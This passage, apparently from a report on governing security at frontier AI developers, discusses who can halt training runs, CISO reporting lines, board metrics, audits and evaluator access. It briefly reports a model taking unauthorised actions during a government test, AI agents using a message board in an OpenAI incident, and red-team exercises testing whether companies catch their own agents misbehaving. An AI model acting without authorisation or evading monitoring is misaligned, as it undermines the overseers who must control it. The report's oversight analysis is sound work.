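|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Full | Depends on what others report | Growth, release dates and the share price |
| CISO | Security budget, but usually no say over the schedule | Strong on attackers and flaws, weaker on what a halt costs | Little to lose from a delay; may play down failures of the security programme |
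| Head of infrastructure | Machines and engineers, but not the research schedule | Strong on systems and repairs | Has to keep machines running and would judge their own maintenance |
| Head of research | Research budget and schedule | Strong on what a halt costs, weaker on attackers | Strongest reason to keep the run going |
| Chief risk or safety officer | Little, unless the board grants it | Broad, with few technical details | Smallest, if the board sets their pay |

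No candidate does well in all three columns. The chief executive comes closest to meeting the definition of an accountable executive, because the other candidates can more easily give the chief executive the knowledge he or she lacks than gain the authority they need.

### Whom should the CISO report to?

A CISO who doesn't own the final decision still needs to reach the person who does. In the IANS and Artico survey of 662 CISOs, 64 percent report to a technology executive, typically the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer (CTO), according to MSSP Alert. Only 11 percent report to the chief executive, and 5 percent each to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and legal counsel, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). Reporting lines also vary with seniority. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue,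 44 percent of CISOs with executive-level titles report to a business leader outside IT (Hunt Scanlon, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*).

Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* compares CISOs who report to chief executives or boards with those who report to IT or another senior executive, and concludes that those who report to the chief executive run better programmes. That may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the company's attitude, because a company that takes security seriously is likely both to have its CISO report to the chief executive and to fund the programme well.

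Others prefer that the CISO report to a technical executive, who can get repairs done. An expert quoted by Fortune (2024) recommends the CTO if the chief executive isn't available, and warns that reporting to the CIO creates "unhealthy tension". The CISO has to protect all of the company's technology, while the CIO may run only the office systems. This argument is especially strong at an AI developer, where the CIO may manage laptops and email but have no say over the training clusters. A CTO who runs the clusters could get the storage server patched quickly, but might also be the person who most wants the run to continue.

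According to a summary on daily.dev, the conflict-of-interest objection to giving the CISO a technical boss is increasingly outdated, because security now has to be part of a company's technology strategy. The summary adds that no reporting line suits every company, and that it matters more for the CISO to have authority across departments and a boss who believes in the work. This reasoning seems right for designing systems. But when a patch requires halting training, the security and research teams want different things, and a shared strategy doesn't settle whose needs come first.

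The argument for having the security chief report to a legal or compliance executive is that it makes security independent of IT's priorities. The public evidence for this is thin. It includes comments from two healthcare technology directors under Gartner's *Who should the CISO report to?*, an online poll of 203 people. Lawyers know when the company must report a theft, but they can't usually reassign engineers, and a legal reporting line could widen the kind of gap between policy and operations that investigators found at Equifax. Legal training doesn't guarantee candour either, since Joe Sullivan was Uber's deputy general counsel as well as its security chief.

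The chief executive is probably the best person to own the decision at a frontier developer. The dispute over the storage server is between the CISO and the head of research, so the person who settles it should be senior to both. If the CISO reports to an executive who also runs research or the clusters, an executive on one side of the dispute gets to settle it.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of a model for the sake of security. It said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

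Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

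OpenAI's main worry was what its own models might do, rather than outsiders stealing their weights. The trade-off was similar, though, because researchers had to wait while engineers secured the infrastructure. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" but didn't quantify them. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An executive has to take that computing power from someone's research budget, which few CISOs could do alone.

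A rule written in advance made the August decision easier, since nobody had to argue from scratch that dangerous hacking ability was a reason to slow down. But someone still had to judge that Astra might have reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not identify who did. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a rule moves discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts has a similar gap, because it makes the safety, security and research teams all responsible for the pause. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects one. If the security team wants to pause and the research team is confident that the alert is false, the published rule doesn't specify which team decides.

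OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This shows that staff without the final say can prompt a halt, though stopping a release does little to protect weights that already exist.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, including unauthorised actions by one of its models during a British government test (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November it announced the longer delay, which moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

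Protecting the weights was one of the two main purposes of the delay, and no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Daily Sabah quotes Dario Amodei as calling the lost time "very substantial in a race" in which leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

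The chief executive announced this decision under his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That suits a decision that affected hiring, research and revenue at once, but it also means that the person who would benefit from an earlier start decides when security is good enough to begin.

Tech Trenches fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. There is still some reason to believe that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in its registration statement that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The October date also suggests that the delay was not a new decision at the end of November.

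Postponing a run is also easier than halting one, because the chips can do other work in the meantime and researchers lose no progress. So Anthropic's delay is only modest evidence that anyone there would stop an expensive run halfway through to patch a server.

### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for claims that somebody controls a frontier AI system. A company must name the person who owns the decision, and a job title or committee doesn't count. It must also give the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. If it has never used or tested the stop, it may admit that instead.

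| What the test asks for | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Nobody; the post's listed author is OpenAI | Dario Amodei announced it, though he speaks of a company decision |
| A date | The framework dates from 2023 and the decision on Astra from 7 August; no date for the 30-minute rule | Training moves from November to January; no date for the power to delay it |
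| A number | Two weeks, and a monitoring cost of about 20 percent; no cost for the delay | At least six weeks, and more than 18,000 fixed issues; no measure of when security is good enough |
| A stop used or tested | Used, by OpenAI's account | Used before the run began, by Anthropic's account |

Neither company fully passes. Anthropic does better on the owner, and OpenAI on having a rule in place beforehand. Neither published how many decisions it changed after someone objected, which is the figure that would help most. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about that figure than about how often a company stops.

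Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that evaluators get access at the companies' discretion, so they are far less independent than bank examiners.

The test is slightly unfair to these announcements, because it is meant for standing arrangements and each company was explaining a single delay. Three of the four people who devised it disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they accept that theory doesn't prove their measures would work. A company could pass by naming a CISO who once stopped a minor test but could never stop a major run. The test works better alongside the questions about budget, knowledge and conflicts of interest.

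A developer could still answer this question for the storage server in a few lines, without helping a rival build a better model. It could publish the name of the person who can halt a training run over a security flaw, when they received that power, how many times they have used it, and the date of the last drill.

### Three workable arrangements

The table shows three ways to divide the decisions. In all three, the head of infrastructure is accountable for making repairs on time, and the board approves the loss figure, which includes harm to others.

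The chief executive should probably own the risk at a frontier developer, because a theft could do far more harm than any department's budget reflects. This works only if few decisions reach the chief executive and each comes with written estimates from both sides. Ownership by the CISO can work if the CISO has engineers and a budget for halts, and if a halt stays in force while research appeals. Ownership by the head of research is close to what the European code suggests, with the added provision that the chief risk officer can stop a run.

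| Decision | Chief executive owns the risk | CISO owns the risk | Head of research owns the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a run for up to 72 hours | CISO | CISO | Head of research or chief risk officer, each acting alone |
| Halt a run for longer | Chief executive | CISO; research can appeal to the chief executive | Head of research or chief risk officer, each acting alone |
| Leave a minor flaw open past its deadline | Head of research, for up to 30 days | CISO | Head of research, for up to 30 days |
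| Leave a serious flaw near the weights open | Chief executive, after a written challenge from the chief risk officer | CISO, or the chief executive by overruling the CISO in writing | Head of research, with the chief risk officer's signature |
| Restart a run after a security halt | CISO after a short halt, chief executive after a longer one | CISO, or the chief executive on appeal | Chief risk officer |
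| Answer to the board for a theft | Chief executive | CISO, except where the chief executive overruled them | Head of research, and the chief risk officer for any risk they signed |

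## How can a board tell whether security is being managed?

A board has to judge how well executives make security decisions, but most of what directors know about security comes from those same executives. For example, a storage engineer may report that a serious flaw will stay open until someone halts the training run. The engineer's manager describes this as a patch delayed by the research schedule, and the slide shown to directors says "patching on track, with minor exceptions". Nobody has lied, but the directors don't learn that the flaw is serious or that fixing it requires halting the run.

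### What a quiet year shows

Directors may take comfort from a year without a breach. Suppose a well-defended company has a 10 percent chance of an intrusion in a given year and would notice 80 percent of intrusions. A badly defended one has a 40 percent chance and would notice only 10 percent. The chance that each reports a quiet year is:

Well defended: 1 − (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.92

Badly defended: 1 − (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.96

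A year with no known security incidents is slightly more likely at a company with bad defences than at one with good defences. For a director who doesn't know which kind of company they oversee, a quiet year is therefore very weak evidence that the defences are bad.

A staged intrusion, in which the board pays outsiders to break in without warning the security team, is much more informative. Suppose the outsiders get in, and that the team would notice 80 percent of the time at a well-defended company and 10 percent of the time at a poorly defended one. If the two kinds of company were equally likely before the test, a team that notices makes the odds eight to one that the company is well defended, and a team that misses it makes them 4.5 to one that the company is poorly defended. Real attackers may be stealthier than hired ones, so the eight-to-one odds may be too favorable.

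### Six measures

A board needs a few figures that executives can't easily improve without also improving security. Any figure can be manipulated to some extent, so the last column of the table gives directors something to ask about.

| Measure | Definition | Question it helps to answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a named owner | Share of all machines and services whose owner is a current employee who has confirmed the role | Does someone have to answer for each system? | The total may leave out machines nobody has found |
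| People and systems able to copy weights | Every person, automated account and AI agent that could move a full set of unreleased weights out of guarded storage | How many ways are there to steal a model? | The count may omit people who could give themselves access |
| Age of open exceptions | Days since someone first granted each exception still in force | Do temporary permissions end? | Granting new exceptions lowers the average |
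| Overdue serious findings | Serious flaws still open after their original deadline, with signed risk acceptances listed separately | Do repairs happen when they disrupt other work? | Staff can lower a flaw's rating or move its deadline |
| Time from first sign to escalation | Time between the first record of a problem and the moment someone with stop authority heard about it | Do warnings reach a person who can act? | The result depends on which sign counts as the first |
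| Results of outside attack tests | How far hired attackers got towards the weights, when staff noticed, and whether the same attack worked again later | Would the defences stop or detect a real attacker? | The company may have ruled its weakest systems out of bounds |

The first measure depends on an accurate count of the company's systems. The finance department can supply one from cloud bills and hardware purchases, which the security team doesn't control. Directors should expect the score to fall at first. If a company has owners for 900 of its 1,000 known systems and then discovers another 500 without owners, its score drops from 90 percent to 60 percent, even though its security hasn't got worse. If the board punishes the drop, it will hear about fewer discoveries.

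The number of people and automated accounts that can copy the weights is probably the most useful of the six, and the easiest to understate. A company might report that 30 researchers and 12 automated accounts have access. But if another 200 engineers can change the programs those accounts run, any of those engineers could make an account copy the weights, so the correct count is 242.

The average age of security exceptions hides the oldest ones, which matter most. If a company has nine exceptions that are 20 days old and one that is 700 days old, the average age is 88 days. If it grants another 30 exceptions today, the average falls to 22 days, although security has got worse. Directors should ask for a list that names the oldest exceptions. They should also measure each exception's age from the day it was first granted, or staff can make an old exception look new by closing it and opening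 an identical one.

Measured response time depends heavily on which event counts as the first sign, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows. Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, which was the same day as the final alert, 22 days after the alert on 27 June, and at least seven weeks after the agents' message board was first seen in late May. Someone outside the team that handled the incident should choose the starting point after reading the logs.

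None of these measures has an obvious pass mark, but a director can still learn a lot from the trend and the worst few cases. The unpatched storage server, for example, would appear in the list of overdue findings next to the name of the person responsible.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company does what it says. They know the systems and are there all year. Their independence depends on who controls their jobs and pay, so the head of internal audit usually reports findings directly to a board committee, which also approves that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. An auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive or the CISO has the same conflict of interest as everyone else who briefs the board.

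Internal audit can check the six measures by recalculating a sample. The auditors could pick 25 machines from the hardware bills and try to find each one's owner. They could also take 25 findings marked "closed" and check that each fix is running. If five of the 25 fixes are missing, directors can tell that the slide is wrong without a technical briefing.

Many internal audit departments were set up to review accounts and contracts, and may not have anyone who understands a training cluster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also consider internal audit too close to the company to give credible assurance by itself. That is right for outsiders who need to trust a developer, but directors are in a better position because they can change whom the auditors report to and hire specialists to help them.

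### Outside attack tests

In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break in. Testers look for unexpected routes and combine weaknesses that would each look minor on a checklist. For an AI developer, the natural target is a decoy file stored and guarded exactly like real weights, so testers can try to steal it without putting a model at risk.

A successful penetration test shows that attackers can reach the weights or training infrastructure. If the testers fail, that is much weaker evidence of security, because they may have had only two weeks and been barred from some systems, while a state can spend years and attack any of them. The board committee should therefore approve the test's scope and receive the testers' report directly. Otherwise, a CISO who wants to hide a weakness could keep testers away from it, and a head of research who doesn't want anyone touching the cluster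 could have it excluded.

Some recent tests at AI developers have come close to this. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, along with some of its security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found flaws the company had missed. Both exercises mainly tested whether a company would catch its own AI agents misbehaving, so they are weaker evidence of whether it would catch a thief.

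### Third-party audits

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which is broader than a break-in test. They define it as rigorous checking of a developer's practices and its safety and security claims by outsiders with access to confidential information. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. These are separate from RAND's security levels, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's security is terrible.

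| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system through its interface, an organisation chart, the company's written statements | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal security documents, records of decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in places they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
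| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware samples, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper describes its costs as loose guesses. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if investment started soon.

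An AAL-1 audit does little for a director, because the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and the director already has those statements. At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, so it is the first level at which a director doesn't have to depend mainly on the company's own account. An AAL-2 audit's million-dollar cost is also small compared with the $4 million cost of the hypothetical 48-hour halt.

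An audit can be accurate but examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer may protect its public product well, with strong logins and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training systems, stored weights and research code comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the product would report favorably, although the product's safeguards do nothing once someone has stolen the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, and they expect there are more cases nobody knows about.

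Auditors have to look at the whole company. They need a list of its models, including internal and partly trained ones, because the least protected version may never reach customers. They also need records of how the company uses its chips, since an unexplained block of computing time could be an undisclosed training run. They have to find out who is responsible for what and interview staff about how decisions really get made. If another firm has tested the company's ordinary information security, the lead auditor should see those results, or each firm may assume that the other has covered the model weights.

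Security can change after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of security and governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after incidents or big training runs, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. A certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. For example, if an auditor approved the storage of weights in one cluster, the approval should end when a copy is moved to another.

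Who hires the auditor matters as much as the access the auditor gets. Financial auditing failed at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, partly because auditors depended on a few big clients. Accountants elsewhere consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Until that happens, the board committee, rather than management, should at least choose the firm. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

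*Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors who work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a bigger market for audits. Nobody has yet shown that audited developers lose model weights less often. The argument for auditing rests on experience in other industries and on the fact that directors can't inspect a cluster themselves.

### What developers have agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the evaluators will check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training are as intended. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026).

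Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and their internal access is roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

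It is unclear whether this covers the security of the weights. Anthropic's commitments include security goals, so METR could reasonably ask to check them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which Amodei says evaluators can check "training, deployment, operational, and safeguards practices", and protecting weights is arguably an operational practice. But the published work so far concerns other subjects. METR has reviewed the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment and on automated research, and the non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In the same report, Anthropic admits that it isn't secure enough against some attackers, and it would be useful for an outsider to examine that next.

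On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a second promise, signing a voluntary accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have an internal team check its controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee receive reports from both. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

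The accord's structure is close to what a board needs, because directors hear from the auditors without going through the CISO, but its controls cover a different subject. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are for monitoring "the capabilities and alignment" of models and making sure the models don't hack anyone. The accord mentions cybersecurity as a potentially dangerous model capability but doesn't mention theft of weights. It also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could buy a thorough audit and another a cheap one, and both would comply.

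The board committee that receives the auditors' reports on model behaviour could decide at its next meeting, without anyone else's permission, to have the auditors also check how weights are stored and copied.

Outside evaluators can look and warn, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, but they can't stop anything, even when their instructions are broad. Developers also choose their evaluators. In November Amodei proposed that legislation include both auditing and embedded evaluators, which might eventually take that choice away from the companies.

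### Could wider reporting create a new leak?

A list of a company's unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker, and each person who reads it is another person to hack or bribe. Directors usually have other jobs and may read board papers on their own tablets. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached, but it now has staff inside Anthropic, which makes it a more valuable target.

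Reports to directors should mostly leave out details an attacker could use. A director needs to know, for example, that the fix for a serious flaw in a system holding weights is 40 days overdue, who is responsible for it and why it isn't finished, but doesn't need the name of the software or the way to exploit it. A committee member who wants that detail can read it on a managed device or in a room at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving directors and executives the full audit report and outsiders a summary.

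Auditors need technical detail, so they should work on the company's machines and leave the evidence there. When one company considers buying another, lawyers similarly give a small team access to secrets and keep that team away from commercial decisions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. A developer can also split an audit so that no outsider sees both how the storage works and how to get into the building.

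Telling directors about an unfixed flaw still carries some risk after these precautions, but the risk is worth accepting. An attacker may find the flaw even if the board never hears about it, and keeping it from directors mainly protects the executive who left it unfixed. The count of people and systems able to copy the weights should still include evaluators' accounts, though most evaluators should have no account that can copy them.

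### What Delaware law expects of directors

Anthropic, OpenAI's business arm and Google's parent company are all incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. The duty goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on major risks, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is more than carelessness and roughly means that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

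Few of these claims succeed. One that survived an early attempt to dismiss it in 2019 was brought by shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. They alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of discussing it, although the company sold little besides ice cream. Model weights are about as central to a frontier developer as ice cream is to Blue Bell, so a board with no process for hearing about their security would be taking a real legal risk.

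The threshold for having a process is low, however. The hack of SolarWinds' software led not only to the SEC's case but also to a shareholder suit against the company's directors, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. One of them received a briefing in February 2019, but neither reported to the full board about cybersecurity before the company learned of the attack in December 2020. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the state's supreme court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The Chancery judge thought the reporting was poor but saw no bad faith. He also gave weight to the lack of any claim that the company's weak security broke the law.

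A board that copied SolarWinds' arrangements could know almost nothing about the security of its model weights for nearly two years and still avoid liability, so winning such a case is not evidence that the directors were managing security.

The last part of the judge's reasoning may help AI developers less than it helped SolarWinds. California now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, including what they promise about weights. If directors learned that their company was ignoring a published promise to patch serious flaws within seven days and didn't intervene, shareholders could argue that the directors had knowingly allowed it to break the law. No court has ruled on that argument in a case involving an AI developer. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, so more people could potentially sue.

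In 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, must watch for serious problems, generally within their own area. The ruling might apply to a head of research who knew about the storage server and kept quiet. Any money from such a suit would normally go to the company, though, so someone harmed by a stolen model would need another way to claim compensation.

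Like executives, directors may prefer not to hear about a flaw they could later be accused of ignoring. But a director who asks about an overdue fix, gets a date for it and checks at the next meeting has a good defence even if a thief exploits the flaw before it is fixed. The minutes should record the question as well as the answer.
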